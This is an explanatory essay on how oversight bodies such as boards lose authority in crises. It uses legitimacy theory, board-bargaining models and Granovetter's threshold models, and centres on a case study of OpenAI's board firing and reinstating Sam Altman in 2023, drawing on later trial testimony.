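# Why safety oversight bodies lose authority in crises, and how they can keep it

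## What gives an oversight body authority

An oversight body is a group whose job is to check the decisions of the people who run an organisation or a government. Examples include company boards, research ethics committees, safety offices and financial regulators. Most have some legal power to stop a leader. A board can dismiss the chief executive, for example, and a regulator can refuse a licence. But a body can use its legal powers and still fail to stop the leader. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as its rules allowed, and he had the job back within five days.

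An oversight body's decision takes effect only when other people act on it, so a body can have the legal right to stop a leader and still fail to do so. After a board votes to remove a chief executive, managers have to take instructions from the successor, banks have to keep lending and the technical staff have to keep coming to work. Any of them can refuse, or wait and see.

An oversight body's formal power is what law, a charter or a contract allows it to do. Its authority is the readiness of others to act on its decisions without being forced or persuaded each time. The body's audience is the people whose cooperation a decision needs, so it changes with the decision. A regulator that fines a bank needs the courts to uphold the fine, while a safety office that grounds an aircraft needs engineers to refuse to sign the release. Alexander Hamilton made this point about the courts in 1788,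 when he wrote that they have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and depend on the executive to carry out their judgments.

A body can also have authority with almost no formal power. Ministers often follow the advice of a national academy of sciences even when no law requires them to listen to it.

### Where the readiness to obey comes from

In *Economy and Society*, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished several reasons why people obey, two of which matter here. Under charismatic authority, people follow a particular person because of exceptional qualities they see in them. A founder who leaves to start a rival firm and takes half the engineers along has charismatic authority. Under legal-rational authority, people obey whoever holds an office because they accept the rules that establish the office and determine who holds it. A taxpayer sends documents to a tax inspector they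 know nothing about, and would send them to the inspector's successor just as readily.

Overseers mostly have legal-rational authority, which comes from the office they hold. The leaders they confront have it too, since a chief executive also holds an office, but some of them are charismatic as well. A board that dismisses a charismatic leader removes them from office but leaves them with their followers.

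Legal-rational authority depends on people accepting the rules, which they can do for different reasons. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, sorted these reasons into three types. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a company tolerates its auditor because a clean audit gets it cheaper loans. Moral legitimacy rests on approval. For example, patients may agree to join a drug trial because they think it right that an ethics committee reviewed it first. Cognitive legitimacy arises when something is so familiar that nobody thinks of doing without it, as when football players dispute a referee's calls without questioning the need for a referee.

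These grounds should differ in how well they hold up under strain. Self-interest can change overnight, for instance when employees learn that a board's decision may wipe out the value of their shares. Approval lasts longer, but only while people believe the body is acting for the purpose they approved of, which is hard if it gives no reasons for its decisions. Familiarity is probably the most durable of the three, but a new or unusually designed body has had no time to acquire it.

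In the 1960s, the political scientist David Easton distinguished two kinds of support for governments. Specific support is approval of a particular decision. Diffuse support is willingness to accept a body's decisions even when one dislikes them. After the US Supreme Court ended the Florida recount in December 2000, Al Gore told the country that he strongly disagreed with the decision but accepted it. He gave the Court diffuse support without specific support, and its ruling held. An overseer's most important decisions, those that stop a popular leader, are the least likely to win specific support when they are made, so they will hold only if the body has already built up diffuse support.

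An oversight body can also appear to have authority when it has none. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many formal structures exist because society expects them, whatever they contribute to the work. They call these expectations myths, and hold that an organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, resources, stability and better odds of survival. To keep those gains without disturbing its work, the organisation lets the structure and the work drift apart, which is called decoupling. An organisation with a decoupled oversight body keeps it for appearance and makes its real decisions without it. For example, a firm might set up an ethics committee and list its members on the website, but send them product plans only after the launch date. Imitation makes such committees more common. Boxenbaum recounts in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that as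 more organisations conform to the myths, the myths become more deeply rooted and the organisations come to resemble each other.

Decoupling is hard to spot in calm times. The committee meets, its minutes are in order, and no one has ever overruled it. Even its members may believe they have authority until they first try to stop something.

### How a successful executive weakens a board

The ideas so far describe authority at one moment. They do not explain why a board that begins with plenty of it should end up with little, through no scandal and no breach of the rules. One explanation comes from economics. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how boards can watch a chief executive who has a hand in choosing them. Their answer turns on how good the executive looks beside any likely successor. The model runs as follows:

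- The chief executive runs the firm for a first period, and the board revises its estimate of the executive's ability in the light of the results.
- The board then either hires a replacement or bargains with the incumbent over two things, pay and who will sit on the board.
- The board, in its new composition, decides whether to take a second and costly look at the executive's ability. A more independent board is more inclined to look.
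- If the second look goes badly, the board replaces the executive. Profits follow, and they are higher on average the abler the person in charge.

The executive enjoys the job and would rather avoid a further review, which can only add to the risk of losing it. Directors want to stay independent. The outcome depends on how much each side would lose if they parted.

Suppose an unknown replacement would bring the company an expected profit of $100 million, and the search would cost $5 million in fees and lost time. Firing the incumbent would then be worth $95 million to the company.

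| Last year's results | Expected profit if the incumbent stays | Expected profit if the board fires, after the search | Loss to the company if the incumbent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 90 | 95 | none (a gain of 5) |
| Ordinary | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Excellent | 120 | 95 | 25 |

The board fires the executive after a poor year, but after an excellent one the executive can ask for anything worth up to 25 before the company would be better off letting them go.

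*The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) explains why the executive would use this advantage to influence board seats rather than to get more money. A board at any moment regards its own degree of independence as about right, so a small move away from that level does little harm, whereas a pay rise costs its full amount from the first dollar.

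To show this, suppose the 120 is an average. There is an 80% chance that the executive is really good and will bring 135, and a 20% chance that the excellent year was luck and the true figure is 60. A board that discovers the luck in time hires a replacement and gets 95 instead of 60. Finding out is therefore worth 20% of 35, or 7. Let p be the probability that the board finds out, and suppose that the time, fees and unpleasantness of watching closely enough to reach p amount to 7p² for the directors. Their net gain is 7p − 7p², which peaks at 1.75 when p = 0.5.

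When a seat falls vacant, the executive proposes a friend whose arrival would bring p down to 0.4. The net gain drops to $1.68 million, so the concession costs the board $70,000. The executive's chance of dismissal falls from 10% to 8%. If keeping the job is worth $20 million to the executive, that reduction is worth $400,000. A pay rise that pleased the executive as much would cost the company the full $400,000, so both sides prefer to put the friend on the board.

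A second step down, from 0.4 to 0.3, would mean a loss of 0.21 for the original directors, so they have reason to stop at some point. But the friend now has a vote, and the new board may well think 0.4 is about right, so the next small step would again seem to do little harm. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) lists the decline of independence over an executive's tenure among the eight predictions of Hermalin and Weisbach's model, and among the five with strong evidence. However, *CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2020) found that the effect of tenure was small compared with the tendency of boards to stay as they are.

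In the model, the board gives up some watchfulness to keep an executive who is probably very good at the job, as four out of five are in the example. A weaker board may even serve the company better. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Almazan and Suarez in which a strong board can threaten to fire the executive at any time, and uses the threat to claw back pay. An executive who foresees this has no reason to put in demanding effort that the board could later exploit. If the board will not fire without good cause, the executive keeps the reward for that effort.

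The model leaves out several things that matter in conflicts between overseers and leaders. Bargaining happens one vacancy at a time, with a board that acts as a single person, whereas a real board can split in a dispute. Hermalin and Weisbach themselves note in their 2003 survey that formal models had yet to explain why directors are so reluctant to challenge a chief executive. The most important omission is how other people react to a firing. In the model, the executive's bargaining power comes from ability alone, and a firing always holds. Suppose instead that dismissal would drive away so many of the staff that a replacement could bring only 60. The company would then lose 65 by firing, against 25 before, even though the executive's ability hasn't changed. Whether the staff would actually leave depends a good deal on what each of them expects the others to do.

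### How a revolt grows or dies

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Granovetter modeled such situations. Each person chooses between two actions, such as striking or working, and the disadvantages of each depend on how many others choose it. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter notes that being one of only a few strikers is risky, especially for people with insecure jobs, so teachers without tenure should have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it.

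Suppose ten managers have just heard that the board has dismissed their chief executive, and each can sign a letter threatening to resign. Each manager has a threshold, which is the number of signatures they need to see before they will sign, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The manager at 0 signs first, which is enough for the manager at 1, and those two signatures are enough for the manager at 2. After ten rounds, all ten have signed.

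If the manager whose threshold was 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person at 0 would still sign. Everyone else would need at least two signatures before joining, so the revolt would end with one.

If r(t) people have joined by round t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where F(n) is the number of people with a threshold of n or less. The process stops when F(r) = r. In the original group, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, and so on up to F(9) = 10, so all ten managers join. In the altered group, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so the process stops after one person joins. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, so a survey of the managers' opinions would have found no difference worth reporting between the groups, even though the board would have faced a mass resignation in the first and a lone protester in the second.

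Granovetter used the example of a hundred people in a square and a riot, and showed that the result did not depend on such a neat row of thresholds. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about six people or fewer riot until the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, when the number jumps to nearly a hundred. Friendship also affects who joins. A person with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 rioters among a hundred people stays out. If friends count double, and fifteen of that person's twenty friends in the crowd have joined, the weighted share of rioters is 52.5%, and the person joins. A crowd with friendships in it seems more like an office than a crowd of strangers does. But friendship does not always help a revolt spread. When Granovetter's team added friendship ties to the perfect row of thresholds in simulations, the chain usually broke, and the most common outcome was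 one rioter.

An overseer can conclude less than one might think from a letter that everyone has signed. Granovetter warns that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", and cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not much want to steal cars but went along because refusing would have lost them status. Some signatories may wholeheartedly want the leader back, while others may have signed only because they feared being the one name missing. Silence can also mislead, because people may keep their willingness to act to themselves, so that many people's thresholds for acting have been passed without anyone knowing.

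If people followed their thresholds as exactly as the model assumes, every confrontation would be close to a coin toss. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who usually follow their thresholds but do the opposite about 3% of the time. Surprisingly, these errors made outcomes more predictable in groups of a hundred at Granovetter's critical point. With exact thresholds, only a quarter of these groups reached nearly full participation. With occasional errors, all of them did, in about 25 rounds, because sooner or later someone joined by mistake and bridged a gap in the thresholds. Groups of a thousand needed about ten rounds, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable even after a hundred rounds.

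The result comes from simulated people rather than employees, and it applies to groups that already lean strongly towards joining. Still, it suggests that when a large workforce firmly backs its leader, an overseer should not count on a revolt stalling because no one joins the first person to sign. A board has only about ten members, so how they will side in a dispute may remain unpredictable.

Granovetter explicitly took thresholds as given and did not explain where they come from. Their origin matters for an oversight body, since diffuse support presumably makes people slow to join a revolt against it. The simple version of the model also assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does and that no opponents try to change the thresholds along the way. In a real dispute, the leader's allies may offer jobs to anyone who resigns, and the board may publish its reasons or threaten lawsuits.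 Thresholds are also hard to measure in advance, so the model is better at explaining why a revolt spread than at forecasting one.

### Four ways of losing authority

An oversight body can lose authority in one or more of four ways. The most obvious is having its decision reversed, either because the body withdraws it under pressure or because someone with more power, such as a legislature, a court or a parent company, cancels it. Reversals are easy to recognise because they are dated and documented. Anyone studying one still needs to find out which part of the audience refused to cooperate, and whether the body could have managed without that cooperation.

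The members can also be replaced. Even if a decision stands for now, the people who made it may leave office or be outvoted by newcomers, and their successors may decide differently. This can happen slowly and politely, as in Hermalin and Weisbach's model of bargaining over vacancies, or abruptly, as in October 1973, when President Nixon had the special prosecutor Archibald Cox dismissed for pursuing the White House tapes. The aftermath shows how much authority depends on the audience. Public outcry was so strong that the administration had to appoint another prosecutor within two weeks, and he went after the tapes as well.

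A leader who wants to avoid a fight with an oversight body can bypass it without overruling it or interfering with its members. The decisions it ought to check go through another office, or reach it when they can no longer be changed. This is decoupling used against a particular decision. Counting how often a leader has overruled the body, which is the usual evidence of its authority, is misleading here because a body that no one consults is never overruled. A better test is to list the largest decisions of the past few years and check which ones the body saw in time to stop.

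Last, the body stays silent even though its members have doubts and the power to act on them. Adams and colleagues describe Warther's model of a boardroom, in which each director has a private impression of the chief executive, and one who voices a bad impression risks losing the seat if the others disagree. Four directors out of seven may then be ready to object as soon as somebody else does, but none will go first. Some directors also do not see objecting as their job. In a survey by Demb and Neubauer, mostly of directors outside the United States, 45% agreed that their work included overseeing top management, while 75% said that they set strategy and overall direction.

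Silence is the hardest of the four to judge, because a body that agrees with the leader is also silent. Even a body with doubts can have good reason to hold back. In a model by Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues, which Adams and colleagues also describe, a board may do well to let a new chief executive go ahead with a doubtful project, because the outcome will teach it something about the executive's ability that it would not learn by stopping the project. A claim that a body lost authority through silence therefore needs evidence that its members objected in private, or would have objected if they had dared.

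None of the four shows who was right. A court that reverses a regulator may be correcting a mistake, and a leader who replaces the members of a bad committee may improve it. One loss can also lead to another. Directors whose decision has just been reversed often resign, and their replacements, having watched what happened, may conclude that it is wiser not to try.

### Why a crisis speeds things up

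In ordinary times, an oversight body has weeks to explain a decision and win people over. In a crisis, people must choose sides before they have heard the case, and the quickest guide is what their colleagues are doing. The threshold model describes this situation. Each round in the model lasts as long as people need to see who has joined, which might be days if news spreads by rumour, or minutes if a shared online document counts signatures. A revolt that once needed a month can therefore be over in a weekend, before the body has finished drafting its statement.

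Overseers also often act on evidence they cannot publish because it is confidential, lawyers advise against it, or a witness asked for protection. The leader usually faces fewer restrictions and can speak to the staff the same evening, and most people know the leader much better than they know the overseers. If the overseers give no reasons, people cannot form specific support for their decision, and the body must rely on whatever diffuse support it has.

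A crisis also makes substitutes scarce. In the earlier example, the executive's departure would cost the company 25. In a crisis, an outsider would need months to learn the business. If the replacement's expected profit is therefore 80 and a hurried search costs 20, firing the executive is worth 60 to the company. The loss from firing rises from 25 to 60, although the incumbent's own expected profit is still 120. Leaders can add to the shortage, for example by keeping able deputies away from the board, but an emergency is enough to produce it without anyone planning it. The shortage also makes bypassing oversight easier to defend, since a leader whom nobody can replace can plausibly say that there is no time to consult.

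A crisis does not always help the leader. If the audience blames the leader for it, the incumbent's expected profit falls along with the replacement's, perhaps further. This is the case in the first row of the table, where the board fires the leader and few people object. The business scholar Myles Mace, who studied American directors around 1970, found them mostly passive but reported that crises were one of the occasions when they did act. Much depends on whether people blame the crisis on the leader's conduct or on the overseers' attempt to check it, and in the first days they may have little to go on except what the two sides say.

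## OpenAI's board and the firing of Sam Altman, 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at many tasks, for the benefit of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded they needed far more money than donors would give, so they created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay them a limited return. The nonprofit's board kept control of both. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

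### What the board could do

Six people sat on the board that autumn. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the company's president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. When OpenAI (2023) announced the firing, it noted that the independent directors held no equity in the company.

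The investors had no way to stop these six people. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI without getting a seat on the board, according to *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023), and venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital had no say either. Shareholders of an ordinary company can vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but OpenAI's investors could not, and the directors had no duty to earn them a return. OpenAI declared in its charter that its primary duty was to humanity.

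The law firm Foley & Lardner, which analysed the episode soon afterwards, doubted that directors could take that declaration literally, because OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation and Delaware courts judge nonprofit directors by much the same standards as business directors. The firm's lawyers had no doubt that the board could dismiss Altman. They were more struck that the board had no one with deep experience of governing a large organisation and no one to represent the people whose money was at stake.

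The directors had much less power over the people they would need after the firing. The staff could leave, and Confino noted that investors could withhold future funding and Microsoft could withhold the computing power that OpenAI's technology ran on.

Vacancies on OpenAI's board weakened Altman's influence over it, although a successful chief executive usually gains influence as seats fall vacant, as Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, counts nine directors at an earlier stage, five of them loyal to Altman, and regards it as a serious blunder that Altman let three allies go without replacing them. Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it did not seem feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

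### The directors' case against Altman

Much of the public evidence about the directors' reasons comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival AI company. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business and enriching themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk's lawyers used the firing as evidence of Altman's character, so former directors and executives testified about it under oath.

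Sutskever wrote the main document, a 52-page memo. He testified that an independent director, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He began the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He sent it only to the three independent directors, by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he told the jury he had spent about a year collecting the evidence.

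Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed what she told him and did not check it. He included a claim that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati. When a lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

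One item in the memo concerned the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared one model to skip this review. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had eventually gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

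Toner testified that she and her fellow directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. She said the board fired Altman for "a pattern of behavior" relating to his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than for any single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley, also a director, described repeated crises that stemmed from Altman's behaviour and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She said the nonprofit structure worked only if the organisation's leaders kept the board informed.

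A dispute over Toner's board seat made matters worse. In October 2023 she published an article praising Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI leaders. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Thezvi, drawing on reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, writes that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to go, though McCauley had not said so. A chief executive who misleads directors about each other can change who oversees him, and thezvi considers this lie alone sufficient grounds for dismissal.

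Altman denied the accusation of dishonesty. According to California Insider, he told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings".

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November, the board announced that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications" with it. The directors gave no example. They named Murati interim chief executive and wrote that they expected a seamless transition. Brockman, who chaired the board but had not known about the meeting, lost his seat too. The directors said he would stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had heard about the firing a minute before the public did.

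The executives then met with the board and argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her remark followed from the charter, since a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity might do better to close than to build something harmful. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he did not think these were among them. The employees quoted Toner's remark against the board in their letter.

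McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports over those days that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Meanwhile, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going in a good or bad direction, and she replied that it was very bad.

On the Saturday or Sunday, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He was very unhappy with the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more open to it, Toner most of all. The talks were extremely brief and ended when Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

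Murati wanted to bring Altman and Brockman back in different roles. On Sunday 19 November the board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's second interim chief executive in three days.

Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new artificial intelligence department, as Good Morning America later recounted. By Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees were signing a letter threatening to quit and join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. Early press counts that day found around 500 signatures, and by late evening Confino reported more than 700, from a staff of about 750. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Nadella, who told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad", said that Microsoft would welcome anyone who wanted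 to leave OpenAI, but that he also meant to keep working with the company and would press for changes to its board.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time. OpenAI later published the terms in messages from Altman and the new chairman. Altman returned as chief executive and Murati as chief technology officer. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman wrote that OpenAI had lost no employees.

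The old directors won some concessions in return. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at first, D'Angelo stayed, and the new board promised an independent review of what had happened. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman on his conditions for returning, which included the old board's departure and the vetting of a new one with Nadella's approval. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that he testified that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while planning to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary.

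### The review and the trial

The new board's special committee, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024, but not the report itself.

WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the board's announcement accurately described its decision and reasons. It also found that the directors had acted in haste, without notifying key people, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. It concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".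 Taylor told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop (2024). The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and returned him to his board seat.

WilmerHale's review is limited as evidence for two reasons. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, got their board seats through the agreement that brought Altman back, though Sutskever, when a lawyer asked, said he had no reason to doubt their independence. The review's finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal also doesn't show that the board was wrong to fire him, since a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it isn't obliged to.

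The sworn testimony largely agrees with the review about trust. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all said they could not rely on Altman's word, and none of them mentioned a plan to slow down research. On safety, the testimony is harder to reconcile with the review. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's clearance, Altman had allegedly been less than candid about whether a safety check applied. McCauley testified that the directors doubted their hold over the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A board that oversees safety mostly by asking the chief executive what happened cannot do so once it stops believing the answers. The directors therefore seem to have fallen out with Altman partly over information they needed to oversee safety.

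That reading is also hard to reconcile with the popular story that cautious directors fired a chief executive who wanted to move fast. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that Sutskever worried Altman was bringing technology to market too quickly, but his memo accused Altman of lying and setting people against each other. Thezvi, who is himself worried about AI risk, thinks Altman's allies spread the safety story to discredit the board.

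Nearly every witness had something at stake. Murati runs her own AI company. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats over the decision they were defending. Sutskever, who also left to found a competitor, still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion in May 2026 and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. These financial ties should have given him a reason to go easy on Altman, which makes his confirmation of the memo more credible, but not the secondhand claims in it.

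The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on any of this. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to sue, and the jurors found that he had known about the conduct he complained of for longer than that when he filed in 2024.

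Musk's two main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, failed on this ground, so his claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed too. The jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's purpose. They also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his case by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They were not asked whether Altman had misled the board in 2023. Musk announced that he would appeal what he called, according to The Decoder's (2026) headline, a "calendar technicality".

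### Why the staff sided with Altman

The directors did not expect the employees to revolt. Sutskever testified that he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". The board's formal power was never in question, so it must have lost authority because people whose cooperation it needed withheld it.

Most OpenAI employees had a financial motive to support Altman. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Employees of private companies rarely get a chance to sell their shares, and at that price even a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million. Altman's firing derailed the sale, and his return revived it. Foley & Lardner's lawyers found it understandable that employees would oppose anything that endangered it. An employee who cared only about the sale, however, had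 a reason to sign the letter threatening to leave but no reason to carry out the threat, because a mass departure would have wrecked the company whose shares they hoped to sell. Staff can also fight for a dismissed chief executive without such a sale, as employees of the Market Basket supermarkets did in 2014.

Loyalty to Altman probably best explains the earliest protests. Brockman and the three others left before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and before any letter existed. Altman had raised billions of dollars, secured the computing power and arranged the share sale, and the staff knew him far better than they knew Toner or McCauley. But loyalty cannot explain two of the best-known signatures. Murati had supplied most of the evidence against Altman and testified that he was "creating chaos". She said she still wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart",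 according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever thought Altman was a habitual liar but signed to save the company. Signing the letter therefore did not prove approval of Altman, as Granovetter warned.

The board's silence made it easier for others to stay silent too. An employee who wanted to support the directors had one sentence to go on, and could not tell whether it referred to fraud or to a forgotten memo. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification while she was running the company on their behalf. Thezvi, drawing on Hagey's reporting, suggests that they kept quiet largely to protect Murati as their source, and did not even tell her why they had acted. That is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's evidence. He told the jury that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", and in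 his deposition he thought it likely that he had shown her the memo. She may have known the complaints well without knowing why the directors acted on them that week.

Publishing the memo would also have been risky. It named colleagues whom nobody had interviewed, and if one of them had contradicted it on the Saturday, the board would still have lost the argument. Toner's and McCauley's own grievances, such as the launch of ChatGPT, did not depend on a protected source, so the directors could have told the staff about them.

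The directors also lacked an able successor who accepted their decision, and they had apparently not made sure of one before they fired Altman. Altman wrote after his return that his leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". If he was right, OpenAI had plenty of able people, but Murati was working for Altman's return within two days. Shear came from outside and had about two days to win over a staff that did not know him.

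Microsoft's offer then removed most of the danger of protesting, which lowers people's thresholds in Granovetter's model. In the earlier example, the revolt of ten managers with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 stopped at one signature. If a rival firm promised each of them a job, and everyone who was waiting for others then needed to see one signature fewer, the thresholds would become 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The number of signatures would rise from 1 to 3, 5, 7, 9 and then 10, although none of the managers would like the chief executive any better than before.

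The number of signatures rose from around 500 to more than 700 in a day, out of about 750 employees, which fits such a chain. It would fit equally well if employees had made up their minds over the weekend and signed as soon as there was a letter. The order of the signatures would help distinguish these explanations, because in a chain the senior and secure should sign early and the vulnerable late. Either way, by the time the last hundred or so people were deciding, nearly everyone else had signed and refusing was conspicuous.

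Signing the letter was also a smaller step than resigning. The letter was a conditional threat, and the board gave way before anyone had to carry it out. No one knows how many of the 700 would have moved to Microsoft and how many would have stayed with Shear once the share sale was off. The directors could legally have waited to find out. Thezvi thinks Altman was willing to destroy OpenAI and the board was not. Toner's remark suggests that at least one director thought the mission might permit destroying the company, but Sutskever had changed sides, and the others had to consider that the company could be empty within a week.

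None of these explanations seems sufficient alone. The share sale and the fear of collapse gave almost everyone a reason to want Altman back, including people who distrusted him. The directors' silence left no argument against his return, and Microsoft's offer made it safe to act. Of the causes within the board's control, the silence and the lack of a successor were the easiest to fix in advance. The board could not have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs, but warning Nadella and giving him a reason for the firing might have made him slower to do so.

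### Whether the board was wrong

Another explanation for the failure is that the decision was a bad one, and the staff, who worked with Altman every day, could see that. Foley & Lardner's lawyers list the signs of poor preparation: the surprise, the exclusion of Brockman, the two interim chief executives, and the apparent disregard for the share sale. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic a day or so after the firing, which gave their critics reason to ask whose interests they were serving, especially since Toner had just praised Anthropic in print.

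There is a strong case that the board's procedure was poor, and much of the evidence comes from its own members and the WilmerHale lawyers. Hearing Altman's answer before firing him would have forewarned him. Sutskever thought surprise was essential because he expected Altman to make the discussions disappear. That fear had some basis, since the majority depended on Sutskever's own vote. The directors could still have spoken to the people the memo named, at least those they could trust to keep quiet.

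The substance is more favourable to the board. Toner and Shivon Zilis, another former director, both described from their own experience how Altman kept the board uninformed, so that claim does not rest on Murati's screenshots. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with it. She works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence needs some discounting. Thezvi concludes that any responsible board would have voted for removal if Hagey's facts are right. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofits for Musk's side, testified that a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and misled others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed those facts.

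However, WilmerHale judged that the conduct did not require dismissal, Altman denied the allegations, and many boards would forgive a good deal to keep a chief executive with his record. A reasonable board could have warned him, set out in writing what he had to report, and filled its empty seats before deciding whether to dismiss him. It could also have dismissed him with better evidence and a successor ready to serve.

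The staff could not have judged any of this at the time, because the memo was kept secret and the testimony came more than two years later. Many of them knew Altman's work first-hand, and some may have had good reasons to think the directors were mistaken, but they could not have known what he had told the board.

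## Market Basket's two firings of the same chief executive, 2014 and 2025

The boards of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, twice fired the same well-loved chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, with opposite results. This is not a safety case, but the comparison is useful here. In 2014 staff walked out and shoppers stayed away, and two months later the owners who had backed the firing agreed to sell their shares to him and his sisters. In 2025 the stores stayed open, and he has not returned.

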